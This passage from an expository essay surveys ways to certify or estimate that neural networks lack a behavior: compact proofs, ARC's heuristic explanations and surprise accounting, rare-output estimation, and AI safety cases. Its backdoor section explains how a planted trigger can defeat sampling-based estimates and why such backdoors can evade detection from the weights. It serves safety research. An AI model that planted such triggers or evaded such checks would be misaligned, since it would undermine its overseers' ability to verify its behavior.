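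A Farkas vector with a million entries would arguably count as an explanation on Lange's account, because it shows by arithmetic alone that no input can trigger the behavior. But Craver and Povich object that this account, which has no requirement about causes, counts too many things as explanations. If necessity is enough, the list of 201 runs also explains why y never reaches 1.5. For proofs within mathematics, Lange looks for more than necessity. For example, the non-real roots of a polynomial with real coefficients come in pairs. An algebraic calculation proves this, but Lange finds the reason in a symmetry of complex arithmetic, whose rules stay the same if we replace i with -i. By that standard, the Farkas vector would explain the result only if it revealed some comparable feature of the network.

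Other philosophers hold that an explanation tells us what would have made a difference. Alexander Reutlinger points out that a circuit of Königsberg would have been possible if some of the bridges had been missing. Farkas vectors explain well by this standard. For Query A, the multipliers are all 1 and the contradiction is 0 ≤ -0.5, so the proof survives if we loosen any one constraint by less than 0.5. With a million entries, we can work out such a margin for each of a million constraints. But it is easy to say what would have made a difference without explaining the result. If we could not arrange our stamps in a 9 by 9 square, we would not have 81 stamps, but the fact that 9 × 9 = 81 doesn't explain why we have 81.

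Philip Kitcher's unificationist theory applies to whole bodies of knowledge instead of single proofs. It holds that the best explanations derive as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. Farkas certificates meet this demand, since one pattern (multiply, add, compare with zero) refutes every contradictory list of linear constraints. But Kitcher also requires the patterns to be stringent, and this one fits any network, whatever it computes, so using it probably does little to make a vector with a million entries explanatory. Hafner and Mancosu also applied the theory to three methods of proving theorems about real closed fields, which are number systems that share the algebraic properties of the real numbers, and its verdicts contradicted mathematicians' judgments.

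Skeptics doubt that there is a fixed distinction between proofs that explain and proofs that only verify. Resnik and Kushner argued in 1987 that whether a proof explains depends on the context. If so, the vector might explain the result to an engineer who searches it for the constraints that matter, but not to a regulator who receives it as a file. *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* concedes that few examples of the distinction are widely accepted, and Colyvan, in *Explanatory and Non-explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, suggests that mathematicians may use more than one notion of explanation. The best reply to the skeptics is that mathematicians often re-prove theorems that nobody doubts, because they want to know why the theorems hold. They would have little reason to do this if all valid proofs were equally good.

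Inglis and Mejía-Ramos instead judge a proof by its effect on the reader. They expect an explanatory proof to draw attention to its important part, organize the information and avoid overloading working memory. A million numbers would overload anyone's memory, but by this standard whether a proof explains also depends on who reads it and how it is presented. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 500,000 copies of the small network, each with its own input, and the query is whether the total can reach 750,000. The Farkas vector has 1,000,001 entries, all equal to 1. The whole proof fits in one sentence: each copy contributes at most 1, so the total is at most 500,000. The number of entries therefore matters less than whether a short description can replace them.

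### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A proof about a model is compact if checking it takes much less computation than running the model on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such proofs to measure how well researchers understand a model. If they know how it works, they should be able to skip much of the checking. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method directly rewards two virtues of an explanation, accuracy and simplicity.

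The test case is a small transformer that reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest, a task called Max-of-K. It has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU units. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points with K = 4, and these were right on 99.92% of all sequences on average. Each copy works in two steps:

- **Attention.** The model attends more to larger numbers. When a number rises by 1, its attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4, so 43 gets about 40 times as much attention as 40.
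- **Copying.** The attention head raises the score of whichever number it attends to. This works for all but the smallest numbers, roughly those up to 6.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this type, returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that program on one model. The theorem is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They measure its tightness by dividing the proven accuracy by the true accuracy. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is as short as possible but useless.

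The table gives averages over the 151 models. The last column counts the numbers that have to be looked up for the proof because no insight replaces them.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Subcubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Subcubic, attention simplified | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
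| Subcubic, attention matrices bounded separately | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) sequences. It treats the model as a table with 64 scores for each sequence, or 2^30 numbers in total.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If a sequence contains several smaller numbers, their combined effect is no worse than if the most harmful one replaced the others. The proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 50, 12, 30, 20, it checks cases such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequences are. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof established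 an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

Subcubic proofs can't examine every combination of three numbers, so they find the worst case for each part of the model separately and add the results. The sum can be much lower than the model's true worst case. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score whenever the last number is even, and another part subtracts 10 in the same cases. The total effect is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and -10, so the proof must allow for -10. Gross and colleagues remove much of this gap by moving the shared effect from one part to the other before they take the worst cases. Without this step, the average bound of the subcubic proof would be 34.9% instead of 70.2%. These proofs also count the model as wrong whenever the two largest numbers are too close together.

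The simplified versions use more of what the researchers know about attention. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, but each score depends almost entirely on the number the model attends to, so a list of 64 values can nearly replace the table.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 subcubic variants. They found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. They could not shorten the copying step much, and they did not fully understand how the weights carry it out. They also learned from the proofs that the effect of the model's direct path from the last number to the output depends little on what that number is, since averaging the path over all possible last numbers hardly changed the bound.

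Short proofs are linked to understanding partly because of how both are measured. The number of operations and the number of unexplained numbers both reflect how much the proof checks one by one. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. There is better evidence from comparing models under the same type of proof, where a model's bound tended to be tighter the more closely its attention table matched the single list. Across all types of proof, though, proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds, because a simpler description of a model almost always leaves something out.

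### From an accuracy bound to an impossibility claim

A proven accuracy of 95.3% means that the model is wrong on at most 4.7% of the 16.8 million sequences, or about 790,000. The true number of errors is around 13,000 on average. The bound proves that errors are impossible when it allows less than one, which here means a proven accuracy above 1 - 1/16,777,216. The query "does any sequence produce a wrong answer?" is then unsatisfiable (UNSAT).

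A weaker bound still proves that wrong answers are impossible in parts of the input region. The cubic proof sorts the sequences into groups, proves that no sequence in certain groups can produce a wrong answer, and counts the sequences in those groups. The 95.3% is therefore the share of inputs covered by UNSAT answers. The remaining 4.7% are undecided, and anyone trying to make the model fail would look there. The percentage also weights every sequence equally, so the guarantee would be far weaker if most users sent sequences from the undecided groups.

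The method also applies to measures other than accuracy. A company could score each response 1 if an unwanted behavior is absent and 0 if present. A lower bound on the average score would then limit how often the behavior can occur.

### Small errors with large worst cases

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that no description fits a trained model exactly. Suppose a description leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1 roughly at random. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically around 1. But unless somebody can show why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the proof will fail even though the model will almost never be wrong.

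This happened with the attention scores in Max-of-K, which come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. They then asked how much the remainder could change the comparison between two input numbers. The table gives their results for one of the models.

| Method | Upper limit on the effect of the noise |
|---|---|
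| Multiply the four matrices and inspect the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them and use the result's largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix separately | 43 |
| Use a simpler measure of each matrix's size (the Frobenius norm) | 2,732 |

The largest singular value is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. On the table's scale, two input numbers that differ by 1 differ by about 7 in their attention scores, so the actual noise is harmless. A limit of 43 would let the noise outweigh a difference of 6 between two numbers. A limit of 2,732 is several times the difference in attention scores between 0 and 63, so it makes the proof useless. A more careful method reduced the limit to 5.67, but the limit rose to 97 when the researchers required the computation to grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

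Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. If so, some facts about a model would have no compact proof, even if researchers understood all of the model's structure. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case, which would give up the guarantee.

### Groups, integrals and language model features

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to choose between rival explanations. Their networks have one layer of ReLU units. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and learns to output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had studied such networks and described different algorithms.

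Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In the simplest case, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the objects swaps these points among themselves. In an ideal network built this way, the right answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one run is enough to measure the margin. The proof puts an upper bound on how far the real network's outputs can be from the ideal network's. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

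The researchers trained 100 networks. The proven accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of them and 100% for one example network, which amounts to an UNSAT answer for all 14,400 pairs. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It proved nothing for roughly half of the networks. On inspection, many of these lacked the structure the explanation describes, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in the researchers' understanding.

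A proof based on one of the earlier explanations, which groups rearrangements into sets called cosets, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. Still, the proofs were more informative than the usual experiments, in which researchers change parts of a network and observe the effect. Those experiments gave similar results even on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true.

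Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a layer of 512 ReLU units in a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers knew what this layer computes but had confirmed it only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate an integral:

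∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b - c))

Here φ runs from -π to π, a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

To turn this into a proof, the researchers bounded the difference between the rectangles and the integral. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, which limits the error of each rectangle. The computation grows only in proportion to the size of the layer, so the proof is much shorter than trying every input. For their main model, the proven bound on the relative error is between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is between 3% and 5%. The bound is loose because rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, and the researchers had no efficient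 way to account for this. The result also covers only the output of one layer and does not bound the model's accuracy.

For each of these proofs, people had to study one type of model and write the argument by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this for language models. A crosscoder is a separately trained program that describes a model's activations at many layers with a single set of features. If the features described every layer perfectly and never influenced one another, a proof could follow each one through the model separately. In practice, each layer adds an error and can magnify the errors of earlier layers, so the limit a proof can establish grows quickly with depth, as interval bounds do.

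The researchers tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They report useful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model. Since 2024, researchers have extended compact proofs to ReLU layers and small language models, but the only bounds on a whole model's accuracy are still for toy tasks.

### Short proofs that do not explain

A short proof can rest on a false description of the model. Wu and colleagues required their program to return a valid bound even when given a wrong interpretation, which could otherwise "prove" an accuracy above the true one. Under this requirement, a wrong interpretation usually produces a loose bound, such as the 0% accuracy bound for the coset explanation. A short proof is therefore evidence of understanding only if its bound is also tight.

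Even a short proof with true premises and a correct conclusion can mislead. Consider the query of whether h1 and h2 can both be at least 1.5. One of its three minimal cores shows only that h1 never exceeds 1, because x doesn't. An engineer who read this core might wrongly expect the behavior to become possible if x could go up to 2. It would still be impossible, because the two units are never active together.

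Similarly, some proofs about real closed fields establish a statement for the real numbers and then use a general theorem to transfer it to all other real closed fields. Gregory Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in a 1979 book, arguing that they "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it" outside the special case of the real numbers. The general theorem shortens the proof without showing anything about the other fields. Compact proofs are partly protected against this because their general theorem has to hold for every model of the given type, so facts about one particular model have to appear in the record of the run and add to its length.

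Long computations can also be illuminating. Yip and colleagues tried every input and found an actual error of 3% to 5%, which is the best evidence that the ReLU layer in modular addition computes an integral. The short proof would hold even if the approximation were much worse. Running the Max-of-4 model on every sequence produces a list of its mistakes. If most of them involved small numbers, an engineer would learn that the model copies small numbers unreliably, which a bound of 70% would not reveal.

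Training can also make a proof short. Suppose a company retrains the small network with a penalty for loose interval bounds and gets y = 0.7·h1 + 0.7·h2. Each unit is at most 1, so y is at most 1.4, and interval bounds alone are now enough to answer Query A. This proof correctly explains that the new network can't reach 1.5 because its weights are too small. But it doesn't explain why the original network couldn't, and it doesn't use the fact that the two units are never active together, which is still true. It also leaves out the training penalty, which is the reason the weights are small. Certified training raises the same issue on a larger scale, as with the image classifiers whose robustness proofs didn't depend on meaningful parts of the object.

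In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, researchers applied the penalty to the crosscoders that describe the model instead of to the model itself. They trained the crosscoders so that a single feature would account for most of each neuron's input, which makes the interactions easier to bound. The strongest feature's average share rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activations almost as well as before. A much stronger penalty raised the share to 80%, but in the middle layer the crosscoder preserved only about half as much of the model's performance as before. A proof based on such a crosscoder might be short because training favored descriptions that are easy to bound, even if the model itself combines many features at each neuron.

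## When no usable proof can be found

When a verifier times out, an engineer can't tell whether the behavior is impossible or the verifier stopped before finding an input that triggers it. If a longer search is impractical, the engineer can shrink the input region, weaken the claim, retrain the network to make it easier to verify, or accept an argument that is not a proof.

The small network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), illustrates the drawbacks of these options. Interval bounds are too loose to settle Query A (whether y can reach 1.5 for x between -1 and 1). If the engineer shrinks the region to x between -0.7 and 0.7, the same bounds limit y to 1.4 and the answer is UNSAT, but the proof no longer covers an input of 0.9. The engineer could instead keep the region and prove that y never reaches 2.5, which helps only if 2.5 is a safe value. (For a chatbot, the corresponding step is to replace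 "never" with "with probability below p".) Retraining produces a different network, which may perform worse.

Each of these changes leads to a proof of a different claim. For a large language model, they may not lead to a proof at all, because a region small enough to verify may contain only one actual prompt.

### Assuming that there is no hidden structure

The main case for arguments that are not proofs comes from the Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit. Its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because "the notion of proof is too strict". The work on compact proofs showed that a proof must allow for the worst case even when small effects look random, unless someone proves that the effects cancel.

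Proving that something has no pattern is notoriously hard. The center's examples include the digits of π, which look random, and the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so that nobody should be able to recover the input. Mathematicians had good informal reasons to believe that both behave like random numbers, but considered a proof out of reach.

The center therefore proposes assuming no structure by default. To build a heuristic explanation, researchers point out whatever structure they have found, treat everything else as random, and calculate a best guess. The best guess for the share of zeros among the digits of π, for example, is 1/10. Such guesses are defeasible, meaning they can change when someone points out more structure.

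Query B, whether h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(-x) can both be at least 0.3, is an example. If x is uniformly distributed between -1 and 1, each unit reaches 0.3 in 35% of cases. Someone who knew only this would treat the units as independent and estimate that both reach 0.3 in about 12% of cases (0.35 × 0.35). The estimate falls to zero once someone notices that h1 can reach 0.3 only if x is positive, and h2 only if x is negative. In a large network, nobody can be sure they have found all the structure that would change the estimate.

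Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. When they find that one neuron detects curves and passes the result to a later curve detector, they assume that no other neuron cancels the signal. A proof would have to rule that out. The center also wrote a heuristic explanation for the Max-of-K model, whose estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. Unlike a proven lower bound, though, an estimate can overstate the accuracy.

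### Measuring an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center uses a method called surprise accounting to measure how much a heuristic explanation explains. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact, given the explanation

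The surprise of the explanation counts the features of the network that happened to be right for the argument to work. The other term measures how unlikely the fact still looks given the explanation. These terms correspond to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound, but the two surprise terms are both in bits, so they can be added.

The center's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It has two halves of the same shape, each taking all eight inputs. Each half contains seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some connections, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, so the query "does any input make it output FALSE?" is UNSAT.

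With no explanation, each output might as well be a coin flip, and 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits. A closer look at the circuit reduces this in three steps:

1. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, and each TRUE then carries only log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.
2. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate. At the seven other pairs of matching connections, either both halves have one or neither does. The halves therefore tend to disagree. Their correlation is -1 at the inputs and halves with each layer of apparently random gates, which leaves -0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%, but the 15 pairs cost 15 bits.
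3. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. These seven pairs cost 7 bits, and the output is now certain.

The last column of the table shows how many of the 256 outputs we would expect to be FALSE, given what we have noticed.

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total | FALSE outputs expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits | 128 |
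| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits | 64 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits | 56 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits | 0 |

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof. The expression "(NOT a) OR (NOT b)" is true exactly when "a AND b" is false, a rule known as De Morgan's law. Applying this rule gate by gate shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. For every input, one half is therefore TRUE, and so is the final OR. The argument doesn't treat any part of the circuit as random. A checker can confirm it with 23 simple comparisons instead of 256 runs.

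Total surprise is a poor guide to whether a behavior can occur. Noticing the OR gate cuts total surprise by more than half, but we would still expect 64 FALSE outputs, so noticing it would help a safety engineer very little.

The method suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and derived the other from it, which fixed exactly 23 yes-or-no choices. An explanation with 23 bits of surprise therefore accounts for everything that made the circuit special. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* sets the same standard for "full understanding" of a trained model, which is that total surprise must not exceed the bits of selection that went into finding the model. If nothing explains a behavior with less surprise than a lookup table, the center accepts the lookup table as the explanation.

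### Whether every surprising absence has a reason

This approach can work only if surprising facts about networks generally have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, even if the reason is not a proof. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about the absence of a behavior.

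The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. In other words, P holds when a particular behavior query is UNSAT.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* says that there is a program V, whose running time is polynomial, that reads a circuit and an advice string and behaves as follows:

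- For every circuit that has property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit, take n = 10. About a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit acts like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is around 10^-445. For general n, the chance is

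(1 - 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ exp(-2^n)

Some circuits do have property P, though, because of a special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The advice string describes this kind of structure, and V only has to check it. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short advice string can describe, and that hardly any random circuits have such structure.

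However, V's acceptance would not certify that a circuit has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n patterns of the scrambled bits matter, and each has a 2^-n chance of giving the unwanted ending, so about 37% (1/e) of such circuits have property P by luck. V must accept all of these, but the untouched bits may be the only structure the advice can describe. If so, V would also accept the other 63%, which do produce the unwanted output, and would therefore be unsound by the standard for verifiers.

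This flaw would disappear if V had to reject every circuit without property P, instead of 99% of random circuits. The advice string would then be a short proof of absence. But deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, so if every circuit with the property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP.

The hardness proof starts with any ordinary circuit D that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1. From it, we build a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. Now give it inputs in which z is all zeros. If D(x) = 1 for some x, the output for that x also ends in n zeros, so P fails. If D never outputs 1, z always turns into ones and P holds. The property therefore holds exactly when D is unsatisfiable. (The footnote in the center's post has "satisfiable" here, which must be a slip.)

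No proof, refutation or revision of the conjecture appears to have come out by December 2026. A refutation would be a major result because it would also show that P and NP differ. If P equaled NP, then NP would equal coNP and a suitable V would exist. The center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. In 2025 Dunbar and Aaronson proposed wide random neural networks as another setting in which to study it. Even a proof would show only that good advice exists, and finding that advice could still be intractable.

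### Triggers that someone has planted

The most serious objection to heuristic explanations is that somebody may have hidden the structure on purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions are all met, each of which is met by one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-18. Confirming this by random sampling would take around 10^18 runs, but measuring the conditions separately takes only about three million.

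Now suppose that an attacker has trained the model so that one trigger phrase satisfies all three conditions, and that one prompt in a million contains this phrase. Each condition still holds for one input in a million, so the measurements look the same. But the true probability of catastrophe is now one in a million, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 10^12.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that finding what triggers a behavior can be as hard as breaking cryptography. A backdoor is a hidden way to make a model misbehave that only someone with a secret key can use. They showed how to plant backdoors in certain kinds of network. If some standard cryptographic problems are hard, no efficient test can detect these backdoors, even with full access to the weights.

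This limits proofs as well as heuristic arguments. Suppose that a clean network lacks the behavior, and that an efficient program could produce a certificate of its absence from the weights alone. A sound checker would reject any certificate the program produced for the backdoored network. Running the program on both networks and checking the results would then tell them apart, which contradicts the theorem. So for these networks, no efficient program can reliably certify the absence of a backdoor from the finished weights. Short certificates might still exist, and someone with more information might find them.

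The center replies that an explaining algorithm could use more information. It wants the algorithm to follow the whole training process and build up the explanation as the model learns. If training planted a trigger, the algorithm could record it in the explanation at that moment. The theorem about undetectable backdoors doesn't rule this out, because it concerns people who see only the finished model. The center expects the algorithm to need about as much computation as training does, and considers doubling the total a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

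However, the user then has to trust the explanation. The center gives the example of a training process that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps an unusually bad one. An algorithm that tracked the search could determine how bad the result is, but might have no short way to prove it. The center accepts this and doesn't require explanations to be checkable. Proof-carrying code, by contrast, requires no trust in the producer. A company that buys a finished model from a supplier it distrusts would gain little from the center's approach.

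Some triggers are also too rare to noticeably affect an average over ordinary inputs. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number used as a public challenge because it is so hard to factor. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains its factors, the probability of misbehavior on a random prompt is practically zero, and an estimate of practically zero is correct. But anyone who knew the factors could trigger the behavior every time. The center therefore wants to estimate probabilities over input distributions in which dangerous inputs are more likely, including distributions that nobody can sample efficiently.

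### Estimating very small probabilities

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan requires estimating probabilities far too small to measure by sampling.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight types of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs per model and input type. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,536 runs,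 so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

Two methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the token more likely, sample mostly from those, and correct for the bias. If an input is sampled 1,000 times as often as it normally would be, each time it produces the token counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. One method adjusts each position in the input separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs.

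Their third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), is closer to a heuristic explanation. It splits the model's final activation on each input into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD doesn't need to find an input that triggers the behavior.

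The table gives the average error, where 0 is perfect. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The column for the best constant guess stands in for plain sampling.

| Model | Best constant guess | QLD | Importance sampling by position | Importance sampling by random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
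| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

All three methods beat the constant guess, but none is accurate. A method would score 1.48 if every estimate were about 11 times too high. QLD did the worst. Its independence assumption was wrong, so extra samples didn't bring it level with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but we could estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

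Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have these probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison without the correction and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates tended to be too high.

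Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If half survive each round, 30 rounds correspond to a probability of about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did best because it errs on the high side. Someone checking for catastrophic behavior might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate overall.

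These results concern single tokens chosen without randomness, after inputs whose tokens are drawn independently. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the behaviors that worry people usually involve long responses or actions. Parulekar and Liu cite a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that handles whole responses. It steers the model toward harmful answers to a fixed prompt and then corrects for the steering.

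Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has aimed to match random sampling without using samples. Its *matching sampling principle* is that for any type of network, some estimator can be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, if it receives a suitable explanation of the weights. The estimator has to deduce its answer from the network's structure. If it runs 100 inputs and gets the same output each time, it isn't allowed to conclude anything about the inputs it hasn't tried. The center first reached this goal for simpler problems. One amounts to estimating how often a single layer of random ReLU units outputs only zeros. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers this and related problems.

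Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended the approach to whole networks with random weights. Their method resembles bound propagation, but what it carries from layer to layer is averages and correlations instead of limits. It starts by treating the activations as if they followed a bell curve and then tracks the most important deviations. For networks of a fixed depth, they proved that it can reach the same accuracy as sampling with less computation, by a factor equal to the number of units per layer. (The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.)

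In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimized the code.

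The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers estimated how often a unit's value would exceed 3, giving their method about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. For probabilities around two in a million, its typical error was below 30%. Sampling with that many runs does worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. The new method outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly two in 100 million.

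Deployed networks, however, are trained, and training can make particular correlations among many units important. A method that tracks only the simplest correlations will miss these. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after every step of training, which the center expects to be much harder. *AlgZoo* is the center's collection of tiny trained models. The center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with just 432 parameters.

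## Using a certificate in a safety case

Somebody has to decide whether a certificate, or only an estimate, is good enough to put the system into use. In many regulated industries, that decision rests on a safety case, in which the company must argue that its system meets a goal set by the regulator in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale. Offshore oil production, railways and high-rise housing adopted it after other disasters.

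### How a broad claim reaches its evidence

A safety case begins with a claim too broad to check directly, such as "this system is acceptably safe in this factory". Its writers break the claim into narrower subclaims, and break those down again, until each is specific enough for a test, a measurement or a proof to support it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt this method to advanced AI. In their framework, the developer:

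1. defines the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and the setting in which it will run
2. lists the unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers
3. justifies assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will follow the terms of service
4. divides the system into parts that are small enough to analyze
5. argues that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself
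6. argues the same for the parts in combination

A certificate would usually be used in the fifth step, so it can't make up for the developer forgetting to list an outcome in the second.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer could make about each part into four types. They illustrate them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The system could not cause the harm even without safeguards.
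- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system could not cause the harm given the restrictions on it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.
- **Deference:** the head of the security company vouches for the diamond's safety. A credible AI advisor judges the system to be safe.

They expect developers to rely on inability first and to move down the list as systems become more capable.

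A proof that a behavior is impossible often supports a control or trustworthiness argument rather than an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues require inability to hold even if the company publishes the weights and anyone can fine-tune the model (train it further), but a certificate covers only one set of weights. If the company relies on a filter to keep inputs inside the certified region, it is making a control argument. If the model is capable of something harmful but provably never does it, the certificate supports a trustworthiness argument.

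Certificates may help most in arguing that a system is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues worry about rare inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically, because evaluators may never sample one while millions of users eventually will. A certificate rules out such inputs within the region it covers, however rare they are.

### What "cannot" means in the cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example of an inability argument. The paper came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). It argues that deploying a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.

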